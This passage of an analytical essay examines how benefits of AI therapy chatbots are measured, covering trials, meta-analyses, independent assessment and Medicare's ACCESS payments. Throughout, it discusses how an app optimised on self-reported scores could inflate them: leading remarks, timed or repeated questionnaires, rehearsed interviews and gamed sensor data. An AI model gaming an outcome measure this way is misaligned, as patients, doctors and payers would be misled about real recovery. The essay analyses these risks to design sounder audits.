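The choice of control group determines which influences besides the treatment itself count toward a trial's measured benefit. People on a waiting list know they won't receive the treatment until the trial ends. In the meantime, they get no attention or encouragement, have no therapist to please and may put off looking for other help. An active control gives people something credible to do, so more of these influences affect both groups and cancel out.

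Suppose symptom scores fall by 3 points in everyone because bad spells pass. A chatbot's specific techniques lower them by 1 more point, and attention and hope lower them by another. Patients also underreport their symptoms by 1 point to be kind to the chatbot. The chatbot's advantage will be 3 points over a waiting list, but only 1 point over an equally friendly program without the techniques.

A Swedish trial tested the effect of what patients believe about their therapist. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, randomly divided 263 adults with social anxiety into six groups. Four received weekly written feedback on their exercises. A language model wrote the feedback for two of these groups, with a psychologist checking each message, and human therapists wrote it for the other two. In each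 pair, the researchers told one group the truth about the source and deceived the other. All participants had agreed beforehand that the researchers might mislead them. The fifth group followed the same nine-week course without feedback, and the sixth was put on a waiting list.

Before treatment, participants found the course more credible when they imagined getting feedback from a human. Yet their later answers on a social anxiety questionnaire did not clearly depend on who they believed had written the feedback or on who actually had. Together, the five treated groups improved by 1.23 SD more than the waiting-list group.

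If expectations very strongly influenced self-reports, telling people that their feedback came from a less credible source should probably have raised their scores. But the trial stopped early, at 263 participants instead of the planned 480, which left only about 44 people in each feedback group, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. People in all four groups also knew they were receiving treatment, and the difference between knowing that and being on a waiting list is much greater than the difference between two sources of feedback.

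### Therabot against a waiting list

Therabot is a language model that its developers fine-tuned on mental health conversations curated by experts. A 2025 trial randomly assigned 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression, generalised anxiety or an eating disorder to either use Therabot for four weeks (106 people) or join a waiting list (104 people). National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* explains that users could start a conversation themselves or reply to notifications, and that trained staff reviewed every reply after Therabot sent it. The staff contacted users to correct any inappropriate replies.

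The research team measured depression with the PHQ-9 after four and eight weeks. Gallagher (2026) reports the average changes in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*.

| Time | Fall with Therabot | Fall on the waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 6.13 points | 2.63 points | 3.50 points |
| 8 weeks | 7.93 points | 4.22 points | 3.71 points |

At eight weeks, people still on the waiting list had improved more than half as much as people using Therabot. An operator that reported only its own users' scores would have claimed a benefit of nearly 8 points, although the product added less than 4 points to the improvement seen in the waiting group.

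The earlier findings imply different answers about how much of the 3.5-point benefit at four weeks is relief from depression. If Therabot's users exaggerated as much as the unblinded patients whom Hróbjartsson and colleagues studied, 2.8 points could come from knowing that they were in treatment, leaving 0.7. If they answered like patients in ordinary psychotherapy trials, blinded clinicians would have found about the same benefit or slightly more. The trial's main outcomes included no clinician ratings of symptoms, so they cannot show which finding applies.

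Users reported that they could trust Therabot and communicate with it to a degree comparable with a human professional, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). That trust may be part of why the treatment works, but it could also make a patient reluctant to report that it hasn't worked.

### Rosie against a book club

The largest contrast comes from a trial of Rosie, a chatbot that answers health questions from pregnant women and new parents. Norell and colleagues, who published the trial in *JAMA Network Open* in 2026, randomly assigned 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups in the United States to Rosie or to a children's book club. The book club sent them a book every month and offered contact with the study's staff. Chatbot users earned 50 cents for each question they asked, up to $45.

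After 12 months, the two groups had almost identical anxiety and depression scores. Gallagher reports adjusted differences of 0.10 points on the GAD-7 (interval −0.77 to 0.96) and −0.23 points on the PHQ-9 (interval −1.05 to 0.59). Negative numbers favour the chatbot, so these results make an average benefit of much more than one point on the PHQ-9 unlikely. The groups also did not differ clearly in emergency visits, postpartum check-ups, contraception or sleep.

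Rosie's null result against a book club does not establish that waiting-list controls inflate benefits, because any of several other differences from the Therabot trial could have produced it. Most of Rosie's users were not depressed. Their median PHQ-9 score at the start was 3, so half of them could not have improved by Therabot's 3.5 points even if every symptom had disappeared. Rosie also provided health information instead of psychotherapy, and the researchers measured its effect after a year instead of a month or two.

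A trial of Woebot, an older CBT chatbot, shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. 2 Minute Medicine's *Mental health chatbot Woebot shown to help with postpartum depression and anxiety* describes large benefits over six weeks among 184 women who had recently given birth. They were at a similar stage of life to Rosie's users, but all had screened positive for depression or anxiety, and the trial compared Woebot with a waiting list.

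The Rosie trial also provides a hint that a chatbot can increase what people report as well as reduce it. Among participants who were pregnant at enrollment, those with the chatbot reported 40% more pregnancy complications at 12 months. Norell and colleagues suggested that using Rosie might have made people more aware of their symptoms or changed what they reported, though chance or differences between the groups could also explain the result. All the outcomes were self-reported, so medical records would have been the obvious way to distinguish between these explanations.

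### Pooled trials of AI therapy

Trials of chatbots usually show a small benefit for depression. Sohn, Ha and colleagues, in *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots*, combined 38 trials with 7,401 participants and found an advantage of 0.31 SD over control groups of all kinds. All the depression and anxiety measures they list are self-report questionnaires, most often the PHQ-9 and GAD-7.

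The newest pooled estimate for generative AI alone is smaller. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Journal of Medical Internet Research* meta-analysis of 20 trials. The meta-analysis found an advantage of 0.21 SD for depression, or about one point on a PHQ-9 with an SD of 5. A stricter calculation widened the interval to include zero, and the benefit for anxiety was not statistically reliable. The reviewers rated 14 of the 20 trials at high risk of bias.

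If waiting lists inflate results, trials that use them should show larger benefits than trials with active controls. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent breakdown by type of control. It covers ten trials with 1,301 participants, and only two of the chatbots were generative.

| Control group | Trials | Advantage of the chatbot for depression | 95% confidence interval |
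|---|---|---|---|
| Book or e-book | 5 | 0.53 SD | 0.30 to 0.76 |
| Waiting list | 3 | 0.19 SD | 0.05 to 0.33 |
| Usual care | 2 | 0.09 SD | −0.21 to 0.39 |

Chatbots did best against books, which is the opposite of the expected order, most likely because the groups of trials differ in other ways. Four of the five book trials enrolled students or other young adults, and chatbots had a larger advantage among young people (0.58 SD) than among middle-aged people (0.17 SD). One trial of 487 people in Malawi, which found almost no benefit, makes up most of the waiting-list group. An e-book about depression is also a weak active control, because reading it provides none of the companionship of a daily conversation.

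The better test compares a therapy chatbot with another conversation partner. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of trials with university students, found that chatbots had an advantage of 0.41 SD over inactive or minimal controls for depression. Two comparisons with another conversational program showed no reliable advantage, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction.

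If larger trials also find that a therapy chatbot has no advantage over another conversation partner, much of its reported benefit may come from having something responsive to talk to. That benefit could still be real, since an ordinary chatbot may relieve loneliness as well as a therapy chatbot does. But both may instead make people more inclined to give favorable answers, and comparing two chatbots cannot distinguish these possibilities.

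*The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention* combined 15 trials and found larger benefits in those with better methods, so poor methods don't always produce larger effects. Careful researchers may keep more participants engaged or build better chatbots.

### Who asked the questions

In 2025, a trial described by ReachMD randomly assigned 995 university students with psychological distress to a conversational AI, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. Because it included both a human treatment and a waiting list, the trial avoids the comparison across different populations that weakens the meta-analyses. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI may help reduce anxiety in young adults* quotes the researchers' view that such systems are probably best as an early or additional treatment. Like most research in this field,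 the trial relied on symptom questionnaires.

| Study | Comparison | Who asked | Channel | Symptom outcome other than self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot, 2025 | Waiting list | Research team at Dartmouth, where Therabot was built | Self-completed questionnaires | None among the main outcomes |
| Rosie, 2026 | Children's book club | Trial's researchers | Self-report questionnaires | None |
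| Feedback from AI or humans, 2026 | Unguided course and waiting list | Trial's researchers | Online questionnaires, weekly and after treatment | None |
| 995 students, 2026 | Group therapy and waiting list | Trial's researchers | Questionnaires, remote at the start | None among the planned symptom outcomes |
| Ash pilot, 2025 | None | Ash app | Questionnaires inside the app | None |

The studies differ most in who collected participants' answers. Researchers collected them in the four randomised trials, so participants could at least believe that someone other than the chatbot wanted their answers. In the AI-CBT pain trial, research assistants even telephoned the patients. Ash presented its own questionnaires, as Nora's app does.

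Hull and colleagues reported that depression in the Ash pilot fell by 0.93 SD over ten weeks among 299 adults with at least moderate symptoms. Because the pilot had no control group, this before-and-after change cannot be compared directly with the average effect in Sohn and colleagues' meta-analysis, which is a third as large. The average change in the pilot also does not show that 57% of participants followed a course that Hull and colleagues classed as non-responding.

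### What an app that scores itself could add

People on Therabot's waiting list improved by 4.22 points in eight weeks. By this rough comparison, Nora's five-point improvement is only 0.8 points more than she might have reported with no treatment.

The effect of unblinded self-report is much harder to quantify. Research on human therapy supports a correction of about zero, while research on blinded and unblinded patients supports one of up to 2.8 points. Both figures describe treatments whose providers did not learn from the scores, including the therapists in Miguel and colleagues' 91 trials. The published accounts of Therabot and Ash also describe training on data other than patients' questionnaire scores. None of this research measures report inflation in a system optimised to lower a self-reported score.

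In ordinary psychotherapy, blinded clinicians find slightly more benefit than patients report, by an average of 0.10 SD. An optimised app should reverse that order if it has learned to change answers more than it relieves depression. In the effort model, when effort spent on changing answers was one and a half times as productive as treatment, 69% of the reported improvement was inflation. If an app gained a five-point advantage over its control group in that way, an assessor unaffected by the inflation would find an advantage about 3.5 points, or 0.7 SD, smaller. That gap would stand out against the usual 0.10 SD in the other direction. None of the five studies in the table above could have detected it, because none had a second kind of symptom measure to compare with the questionnaires.

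## What independent measurement can and cannot fix

Someone other than the operator could supply the second measure that those studies lacked. How much this helps depends on what that person takes over. An operator might move a questionnaire to a different screen, change nothing else, and call it independent.

### Five degrees of independence

If critics ask the operator of Nora's app for better evidence, the easiest response is to put the nine questions on a plain screen in the same app, away from the graph and the therapist's voice. This removes a few cues about the hoped-for answer, but Nora still knows that she is answering the app, and the operator still decides when she sees the screen.

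The operator could instead question Nora through a separate system, such as a text-message service with no access to her therapy. The AI therapist then can't comment on her answers as she gives them. But the operator still writes the messages, so it can try several wordings and keep the one that produces the lowest scores. If Nora notices the company's name, she may also answer as politely as before.

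An outside body, such as a university, could send the questionnaire and keep the answers. Nora has no need to be polite to the university about the app, and the operator cannot alter the wording. The weak point is the list of patients. If the operator supplies it and decides when each person gets the questionnaire, it can leave out those who have stopped using the app and schedule the rest for the day after a good session.

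That gap closes if the outside body also chooses whom to ask and when. The body gets every patient's name on the day they enrol, before anyone can tell who will do well. It picks the dates without telling the operator and sends everyone the same reminders. The app can no longer prepare Nora for a particular day, though it can still influence how she answers on any day.

Finally, a blinded clinician could interview Nora and make the rating. If the operator has no control group, it can hide the date of each interview from the clinician instead of the treatment. Someone records interviews before and after treatment and cuts out any mention of the app, and the clinician rates the recordings in random order. The clinician then cannot rate week eight more favourably just because they expect patients to improve.

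### The patient remains the assessor

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research, publishes a tool called RoB 2 for judging the risk of bias in randomised trials. Part of it concerns who assessed the outcome and whether that person knew which treatment the patient received. For anything patients report about themselves, Cochrane counts the patient as the assessor, "even if a blinded interviewer is questioning the participant". Its *RoB 2.0 guidance* (2019) calls the interviewer only a "facilitator of the measurement".

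A trial of talking therapy that uses the PHQ-9 as its outcome measure is therefore rated at least "some concerns", because the patients know they had therapy. The rating rises to "high" if this knowledge probably affected their answers. Cochrane's example is pain at the end of a course of acupuncture, in a trial comparing acupuncture with no treatment.

In the case where Nora's score fell from 16 to 11 but her depression eased by only three points, suppose half a point of the inflation came from politeness to the app and the other one and a half from a more lenient standard for what counts as a bad night. A researcher who telephones her in week eight will record 11.5, because the call removes only the effect of politeness. The operator could then announce that independent assessors had confirmed 90% of the improvement, when only 60% of it was real.

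Nora's expectations and memories also stay the same no matter who calls. She may believe that eight weeks of therapy must have helped, or remember the past fortnight as better than it was because the app kept bringing up the good days. In either case, she will give the university the same answers she would have given the app.

Having someone other than the treatment provider ask the questions still helps. Cochrane advises that the risk of bias may be lower if an independent researcher conducts the interview instead of the person who provided the care. But removing the rest of the inflation in the scores requires a measure that depends less on the patient's own judgement.

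### Interviews by clinicians

A clinician's rating is classed separately in RoB 2 because the clinician interprets what the patient reports. An interviewer can ask Nora how many nights she woke, for how long, and what she did the next day, so a lenient standard distorts the rating less. Some interviewers also score things the patient never mentions. The interview Keller and colleagues used with adolescents in hospital covers three non-verbal signs, including facial expression.

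Interviews and questionnaires agree fairly well, and better after treatment than before it. Keller and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of studies with adults in which the correlation between the Beck questionnaire and the clinician-rated Hamilton scale rose from 0.56 before treatment to 0.77 after it. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* reports a meta-analysis by Negeri and colleagues that compared the PHQ-9, at a cutoff of 10, with semi-structured diagnostic interviews. The questionnaire identified 85% of the people classed as depressed in the interviews and ruled out depression in 85% of the others.

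Some disagreement is therefore normal. Suppose interviews find that 40 of 100 treated patients are still depressed. At those rates, the PHQ-9 would miss 6 of the 40 and wrongly flag 9 of the other 60, even without report inflation. If an app had lowered everyone's answers, the PHQ-9 would miss more depressed patients and wrongly flag fewer of the others. Disagreement alone proves little, so an auditor should look for that pattern.

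A psychologist's audit of England's talking therapy programme, which measures its own results with the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 questionnaires, shows how hard such a comparison can be to interpret. Scott (2018), in *Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT)*, gave 90 of the programme's clients a standard diagnostic interview and found that 9% had recovered, while the programme claimed almost half. The clients were all making personal injury claims, and many had attended few or no treatment sessions. Scott was the only assessor and knew that they had used the service. Even on the programme's own questionnaires, only 6 of the 25 clients with usable scores had recovered, so most of the gap could come from who was in the sample.

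One of Scott's cases shows what an interview can add. A client with a phobia of travelling by car had a phobia score of zero, and the service discharged her. She no longer avoided cars, but was still highly anxious in them and still met the criteria for a phobia.

A treating system can still influence the clinician's assessment through the patient. If Nora's app has taught her that a bad night "wasn't really a problem", she may tell the clinician the same and give fewer details unless pressed. An operator that knew the interview questions could also have the app rehearse them with her.

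### Reports from relatives

Nora's daughter could fill in the questionnaire about her mother. Kroenke, Stump and Monahan (2022), in *Agreement between older adult patient and caregiver proxy symptom reports*, compared the two kinds of report in 188 pairs of older patients and caregivers, mostly their children or partners. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.58 for pain, 0.28 for anxiety on the GAD-7, and 0.25 for depression on the PHQ-9 without its item on suicidal thoughts.

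Agreement between patients and caregivers was lowest, at 0.06, on the item about slow or restless movement, where a relative ought to be most useful. Few of these patients had severe symptoms, which makes agreement harder to detect. Inconsistent answers cannot explain all of the disagreement. When interviewers called back a day later, the caregivers' depression ratings agreed with their earlier ones at 0.92 and the patients' own at 0.63. If both groups had been rating the same thing with only that much inconsistency, their ratings would have correlated at about 0.76, but the observed correlation was 0.34.

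The averages were much closer, at 5.0 points from patients and 5.2 from caregivers. Relatives' ratings might therefore be a useful check on the average for a large group, even though they are a poor check on a single patient. However, Kroenke and colleagues found that caregivers tended to underrate symptoms that patients reported as severe. If relatives underrate depression at the start of treatment and rate it accurately once it is mild, their ratings will understate the recovery and make an effective app look worse than it is.

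An app can also change what relatives see. Suggesting that Nora share one good thing with her daughter each day could be good therapy. But Nora already worries about being a burden, and if the suggestion led her to stop mentioning the bad things, her daughter's ratings would improve even if Nora felt no better.

### Work, school, hospitals and prescriptions

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) linked the therapy records of 842,127 people in England to their tax records, which do not depend on anyone's mood. According to ONS's *The impact of NHS Talking Therapies on monthly employee pay* (2024), completing treatment raised the chance of being in paid work by at most 1.5 percentage points over seven years, and monthly pay by at most £17. ONS used people who dropped out of treatment to allow for ageing and changes in the economy. The journal version, *The effect of adult psychological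 therapies on employment and earnings* (2026), adds that comparing people with their own earlier records helps to allow for natural recovery.

ONS also divided patients by their questionnaire results. The chance of paid work rose by up to 1.0 percentage point among those who had improved or recovered, and had fallen by 0.8 points after five years among those who had not changed or had got worse. This is useful evidence for self-report, because the answers carried some information about patients' later lives even though the service that treated them also collected the answers. If an AI therapist's patients showed the same falls in score without any such difference in employment, that would be a warning sign.

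Detecting effects this small requires very large samples. If 70% of patients have jobs, an auditor would need about 14,400 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-percentage-point difference. Measuring employment also leaves out many patients. The ONS analysis covered people aged 25 to 60 at referral and excluded the retired, so Nora would not have been in it.

Therapy reduces sick leave faster when it is aimed at doing so. *Metacognitive therapy and work-focus for patients with depression, anxiety or comorbid depression* (Gjengedal, Hannisdal and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 236 Norwegians on sick leave to a waiting list or to therapy that included a plan for returning to work. After 12 weeks, the national registry showed that 39% of the treated group and 20% of the waiting group were back at work. In the patients' own reports, the figures were 42% and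 18%. The slightly larger advantage in the self-reports isn't necessarily inflation, because the registry counted everyone who was no longer on sick leave, while the self-reports counted only full-time work.

Psychological treatment in general has had a much smaller effect on sickness absence, about 0.13 SD according to *Practical pathway for the management of depression in the workplace*. Work can also recover later than mood. In the review *Work-focused cognitive behavioural therapy for common mental disorders*, about 56% of participants were back at work when treatment ended and 87% at follow-up. A lack of change in work outcomes in week eight is therefore weak evidence that a fall in symptom scores was false.

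An operator paid when patients find work could enrol people who were likely to find jobs anyway, or have its app press patients to return to work before they were ready. School attendance has the same weakness as a measure for younger patients, since a child can be in class every day and still be depressed.

Hospital admissions and prescriptions record decisions by people who may know about the treatment, so they are less objective than they look. Cochrane considers such decisions usually likely to be influenced by that knowledge. Nora's doctor might see the graph of her falling symptom scores and decide against an antidepressant. Her prescription record would then seem to confirm her improvement, although the doctor's decision was based on the same scores. In chronic pain, a doctor might reduce a patient's painkillers because the pain has eased or because a report overstated the improvement.

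Hospital admissions are rare among people with moderate depression, and good care can increase them. An app that detects suicide risk and sends patients to hospital will have more admissions than one that misses it. Rewarding an operator for fewer admissions or prescriptions would be risky, because the operator could earn the reward if its app discouraged patients from seeking help or taking their medicines.

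### Phones and watches

A watch can record sleep and movement without asking Nora anything. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) pooled 16 studies in *The Performance of Wearable Device–Based Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Depression* and found that software using wearable data correctly identified 89% of depressed cases and 93% of healthy ones.

But 11 of those studies reused recordings from the same 55 people, and most of the 16 tested whether software could distinguish depressed people from healthy ones, whereas an auditor needs to know whether the same person has improved. In *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction of Depression*, a review of long studies of diagnosed patients, only one of nine studies distinguished worsening, relapse and recovery. The models in *Using wearable data to detect depression severity across clinical and non-clinical samples*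 relied heavily on differences between the outpatients and the students it studied.

The best evidence on individuals comes from a German study that followed people with recurrent depression for up to a year. In *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*, Schreynemackers, Leimhofer and colleagues (2026) built separate models for each participant from 130 measures, including sleep, calls, movement and tone of voice. They tested whether these models predicted the person's daily symptom ratings better than the person's own average did. Of the 11 people with enough data, simple models did better for 8 and complex models did better for 8, though not all the same people. The improvement ranged from 0.05 to 1.23 points on a 20-point scale.

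Schreynemackers and colleagues point out that the meaning of a sensor reading can change as a person's routines and treatments change. Once Nora starts walking with her neighbour on Thursdays, her step count will reflect those planned walks as well as her mood.

A more basic problem for detecting report inflation is that these models learn what depression looks like from questionnaires or daily ratings. If Nora's ratings become more lenient during treatment and the model keeps learning from them, it will learn to score the same sleep patterns and step counts as an improvement. An auditor could freeze the model before treatment starts, but it would be less able to adapt to real changes in her routine.

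Sensor measurements are also easy to game. In the study of outpatients and students, one of the strongest predictors was the most steps a person took in one day, and an app could raise that number by getting people to take one long walk a week. It could also remind them to wear the watch on good days. For back pain, more walking may itself be a goal of treatment, but a patient can walk further and still be in just as much pain.

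### Asking again after treatment ends

Some inflation, such as the effect of the phrase that played down Nora's bad nights, should fade once the system stops treating the patient. She also has less reason to please an app she no longer uses. Cochrane likewise advises that knowledge of the treatment may matter less when researchers measure the outcome long afterwards, especially if patients have had other treatments since.

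*Improving access to psychological therapy* describes a 2008 follow-up by an early English therapy service that had collected data only until the last session. The service posted questionnaires to 165 former patients an average of 42 weeks after treatment, telephoned those who did not reply, and got answers from 60. Their average PHQ-9 score was 15.1 before treatment, 7.4 at the end of treatment, and 8.5 at follow-up. The 1.1-point rise after treatment was small enough to be due to chance.

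Even a reliable rise in questionnaire scores could mean relapse instead of fading inflation, but a blinded interview at both times would help to tell them apart. If patients have relapsed, the interview ratings should rise too. Fading inflation is the better explanation if the questionnaire scores rise by two points while the interview ratings stay the same.

An operator can weaken this check by never fully ending the treatment. A monthly message from the AI therapist asking how Nora is doing would maintain the relationship and keep the phrase in use, so the outside body needs to know when all contact stopped.

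### What each remedy removes

The table lists the main ways a reported improvement can be larger than the real one. The columns for blinded interviews and later follow-up assume that an outside body chooses whom to ask and when.

| Source of inflation | Another screen or system of the operator | Outside body asks | Outside body also chooses when and whom | Blinded interview | Records and sensors | Follow-up after treatment |
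|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness to the asker | Reduces | Removes | Removes | Removes | Removes | Removes |
| Gratitude towards the app | Leaves | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Removes | Reduces |
| Guessing the hoped-for answer | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Removes | Reduces |
| Wanting to look well | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Removes | Leaves |
| Leading remarks just before the questions | Reduces | Reduces | Removes | Removes | Removes | Removes |
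| A favourable moment | Leaves | Leaves | Removes | Removes | Removes | Removes |
| Missing answers | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Leaves |
| Unusually high first answers | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Removes | Leaves |
| A more lenient standard | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces | Removes | Reduces |
| A distorted memory of the fortnight | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces | Removes | Reduces |

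These entries are judgements based on how each remedy works, since nobody has tested all of them on an AI therapist. The entries for gratitude assume that the outside body promises not to pass on individual answers. Records and sensors do best because the patient never answers a question, but they miss most of what depression is like and can be gamed in other ways. A second questionnaire before treatment would be a cheap way to reduce the problem of high first answers, whoever sends it.

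Several measures protect better than one, but they also give the operator more results to choose from. In one of Cochrane's examples of bias, a trial has both clinicians' and patients' ratings but reports only the more favourable. The operator should therefore have to name its main measure before the results come in.

### Cost, missing patients and the patient's own word

Interviews are expensive. At 40 minutes each, interviewing 10,000 patients before and after treatment would take more than 13,000 hours. A sample can be enough to judge an operator's overall results, and interviewing 200 patients twice would take about 270 hours. Among the questionnaire options in the table, the largest gains come from letting an outside body choose the patients and dates. The questionnaire itself costs no more when a university sends it.

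A stronger objection to independent measurement is that it can miss many patients. The early English follow-up got replies from only 60 of the 165 eligible patients (36%). If 42% of those 60 had recovered, as the service reported, the true rate among all 165 could be anywhere from 15% to 79%, depending on how many of the others had recovered. Keller and colleagues had both kinds of rating for all 224 adolescents at the start but for only 107 after 28 weeks, mainly because researchers could not reach patients who had left hospital. Cochrane suggests that data from 95% of participants will often be enough. Metapsy's *Domain 3*, a set of rules for reviewing psychotherapy trials, uses a threshold of 70% in each group.

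Patients stop answering questionnaires inside an app too. In the two trials of depression apps described earlier, half of the participants answered nothing after the baseline. An outside body can at least collect a second contact number at enrolment and telephone people who have deleted the app. Administrative records help with those who never reply. For example, the Norwegian sick-leave registry had no missing data.

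The most serious objection to outside measurement is that it overrides what patients say about themselves. Miguel and colleagues found no reason in their comparison to dismiss self-reports by default. They also cite a study of drug treatment by Uher and colleagues, who recommended self-report if researchers could use only one measure. Patients' and relatives' ratings also agree poorly, which is another reason not to let somebody else's rating replace the patient's.

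None of this requires anyone to correct Nora's answers. If an auditor finds that the app's patients improved on average by five points on its own questionnaire but by three in blinded interviews, that counts against the operator's claimed results. It does not show that Nora's 11 should have been 13, and her doctor should still take her answers seriously. In chronic pain, where there is no better source than the patient, the outside body can ask for the same rating at a time the treating system does not control.

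## A live case: Medicare payment for reported improvement

Medicare has begun paying organisations for reductions in patients' questionnaire scores, which the organisations collect themselves. Its ACCESS model, which started on 5 July 2026, is a ten-year national test of paying for technology-supported care by results. Participation is voluntary for both organisations and patients, and patients must be in Original Medicare, which the government runs directly, rather than a private Medicare plan. The model opened with four tracks: two for heart, kidney and metabolic conditions, one for chronic musculoskeletal pain, and one for depression and anxiety.

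CMS wants Medicare patients to have access to services in which an application delivers treatment directly while a clinician oversees it. One of its examples is a group of clinicians who supervise the use of a CBT app.

### What Nora's five points would earn

Suppose Nora joins ACCESS through the operator of her app. The operator can earn up to $180 for her first year of care. Medicare pays 80% of that, or $144, and Nora owes the other $36 unless the operator waives this share for all its patients. Under CMS's payment terms for July 2026 to December 2027, Medicare pays the operator $12 a month until it has paid $72, and holds back the remaining $72 until the year ends. The operator can earn half as much for a second year of care as for the first.

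To count as a success, Nora must meet every target in her track. Her fall from 16 to 11 on the PHQ-9 just meets the depression target. Her GAD-7 score must fall by at least four points if it started at 10 or more, or finish below 10 if it started lower. The operator must also report her scores on time every quarter.

The final payment depends on the share of the operator's patients who succeed. If at least half do, the operator keeps the full payment. Below that, Medicare reduces the payment in proportion, but by no more than half.

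| Patients who meet all targets | Medicare's payment per patient |
|---|---|
| 25% or fewer | $72.00 |
| 40% | $115.20 |
| 49% | $141.12 |
| 50% or more | $144.00 |

This makes some successes worth more than others. For an operator with 100 patients, going from 49 successes to 50 raises Medicare's total payment from $14,112 to $14,400. The $288 gain is twice what Medicare pays for one patient's whole year. A 51st success adds nothing to the payment. Neither does another success when the success rate is below 25%, although CMS may remove organisations that perform that badly.

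It is hard to tell how demanding the 50% threshold is. PHQ-9 scores on Therabot's waiting list fell by an average of 4.22 points in eight weeks. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 5 points, about 48% of these people would have met Medicare's depression target without using the chatbot. However, they were not Medicare patients, and some would have missed the anxiety target.

On the other hand, CMS counts patients who leave or stop replying as failures. If an operator lost half of its patients' answers after the baseline, as happened in the two trials of depression apps, all the other patients would need to succeed. The operator therefore has equally good reasons to keep patients answering and to want their scores to be low.

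Medicare can also cut the payment by up to a quarter if more than 10% of patients start certain services for the same condition with another Medicare provider. It applies only the larger of the two cuts. CMS wants to avoid paying twice. For depression, its first list of such services included the start of ordinary psychotherapy. CMS has since removed that from the list and added psychiatric diagnostic evaluations, so an operator now has a small reason to prefer that no outside psychiatrist examine its patients. Such an examination is one of the few ways anyone might notice that a score is too low.

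### Who has joined

By April 2026, CMS had accepted more than 150 organisations, most of which had never served Medicare patients, according to PALTmed (2026), a medical society for long-term care. The number was close to 200 when the model began in July. They include Headspace, Noom, Weight Watchers and Withings (O'Reilly, *CMS ACCESS Model launches in July*).

Limbic, with its AI voice agent for CBT, is the clearest example of a participating company that uses AI to treat people. Other participants may not use AI this way.

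Software that treats a disease may need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a company can market it. Through a pilot called TEMPO, a manufacturer without that authorisation can ask the FDA not to enforce the requirement while ACCESS participants use its product. According to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*, patients must give extra consent, and the manufacturer may have to collect and report data on how the product performs. Those data may later support an application for FDA marketing authorisation. If they include PHQ-9 scores that the operator collected, any report inflation could affect the FDA's decision as well as Medicare's payment.

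ACCESS is already growing. Vaidya (2026), in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*, reported in September that CMS would add tracks for heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, substance use disorders and tobacco cessation, doubling the number of tracks to eight. According to CMS's *ACCESS for Primary Care Providers and Referring Clinicians*, these start on 1 April 2027, along with a follow-on track for chronic pain, which currently earns nothing after the first year. In November, Medicare was mailing letters about ACCESS to its beneficiaries, according to NCPA's *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026), written for pharmacists.

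### A cuff for blood pressure, a form for depression

CMS requires participants to measure blood pressure with a validated upper-arm cuff that transmits time-stamped readings from a source CMS can verify. Each submission must average at least three readings, and nobody may enter a value by hand. Blood sugar and cholesterol results must come from laboratories, approved devices or health data networks. Weight is the only physical measure that patients may report themselves, from a scale at home.

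For depression, anxiety and pain, the patient's own answers are the measure, and the organisation that Medicare pays for good answers also collects them. CMS has set several rules to protect these scores:

- Participants may not change a questionnaire's wording, answer options, order or layout.
- Electronic forms may not preselect an answer or jump ahead automatically, and patients must be able to go back.
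- Participants must give CMS screenshots and copies of the version that patients see.
- They must keep a record of the source, date and method of every score.
- A medical director, whom the participant employs or contracts, must take reasonable steps to validate the data.

CMS may audit participants at random or because their data look unusual, and it can withhold or recover payment if a participant cannot substantiate a score.

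These rules should work well against invented scores and rigged forms. But auditors who follow them check only where a score came from. If Nora did tick boxes that add up to 11, the operator's records will be in order even if her depression is severe enough for a 13.

The targets for pain are easy to meet. Most patients can use two PROMIS questionnaires, one on how much pain interferes with their lives and one on physical function. Both are standard self-report scales on which the US population averages 50 with an SD of 10. CMS requires a two-point improvement on each, or 0.2 SD. If pain patients' first answers were too high by 0.29 SD, the gap that Shrout and colleagues found among students, that error alone would produce the required change in pain interference for the average patient.

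Treatment in this track can count as a success even if the patient's 0-to-10 pain rating does not improve. The rating can rise by two points without counting against the operator. CMS designed the track to restore function, which is also the aim of many pain programmes.

### Half a year to choose the final score

CMS first planned to require final scores at the end of the year, even from patients who had met their targets earlier, to make sure that improvements lasted. Under its later payment terms, an operator treating depression, anxiety or pain may submit the final scores at any time from about day 185. If the patient gets worse afterwards, the success still counts, and CMS uses the later scores only for monitoring, audits and evaluation.

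A questionnaire score stays valid for 15 days, and neither the payment terms nor the Request for Applications prohibits an operator from giving the questionnaire more often than it reports scores. Suppose Nora's depression doesn't change, and her app asks the nine questions 13 times, every two weeks from day 185 to the end of the year. The operator submits the first score that is at least five points below her baseline.

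As before, assume that temporary influences on each score have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points and are unrelated from one questionnaire to the next. A single final questionnaire would then show a five-point fall 8% of the time, and at least one of the 13 questionnaires would show one 38% of the time. This can happen without the operator intending it, since reporting a success as soon as it appears may seem sensible.

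CMS would at least have the data to notice if the operator picked scores because they were low. The operator must keep sending quarterly scores to bill for the rest of the year, and the later scores will tend to be higher.

The operator could similarly influence the baseline. It has 60 days to submit the score, so it could question the patient more than once and send the highest result. It also earns the higher first-year payment only if the patient scores at least 10 on one of the two questionnaires.

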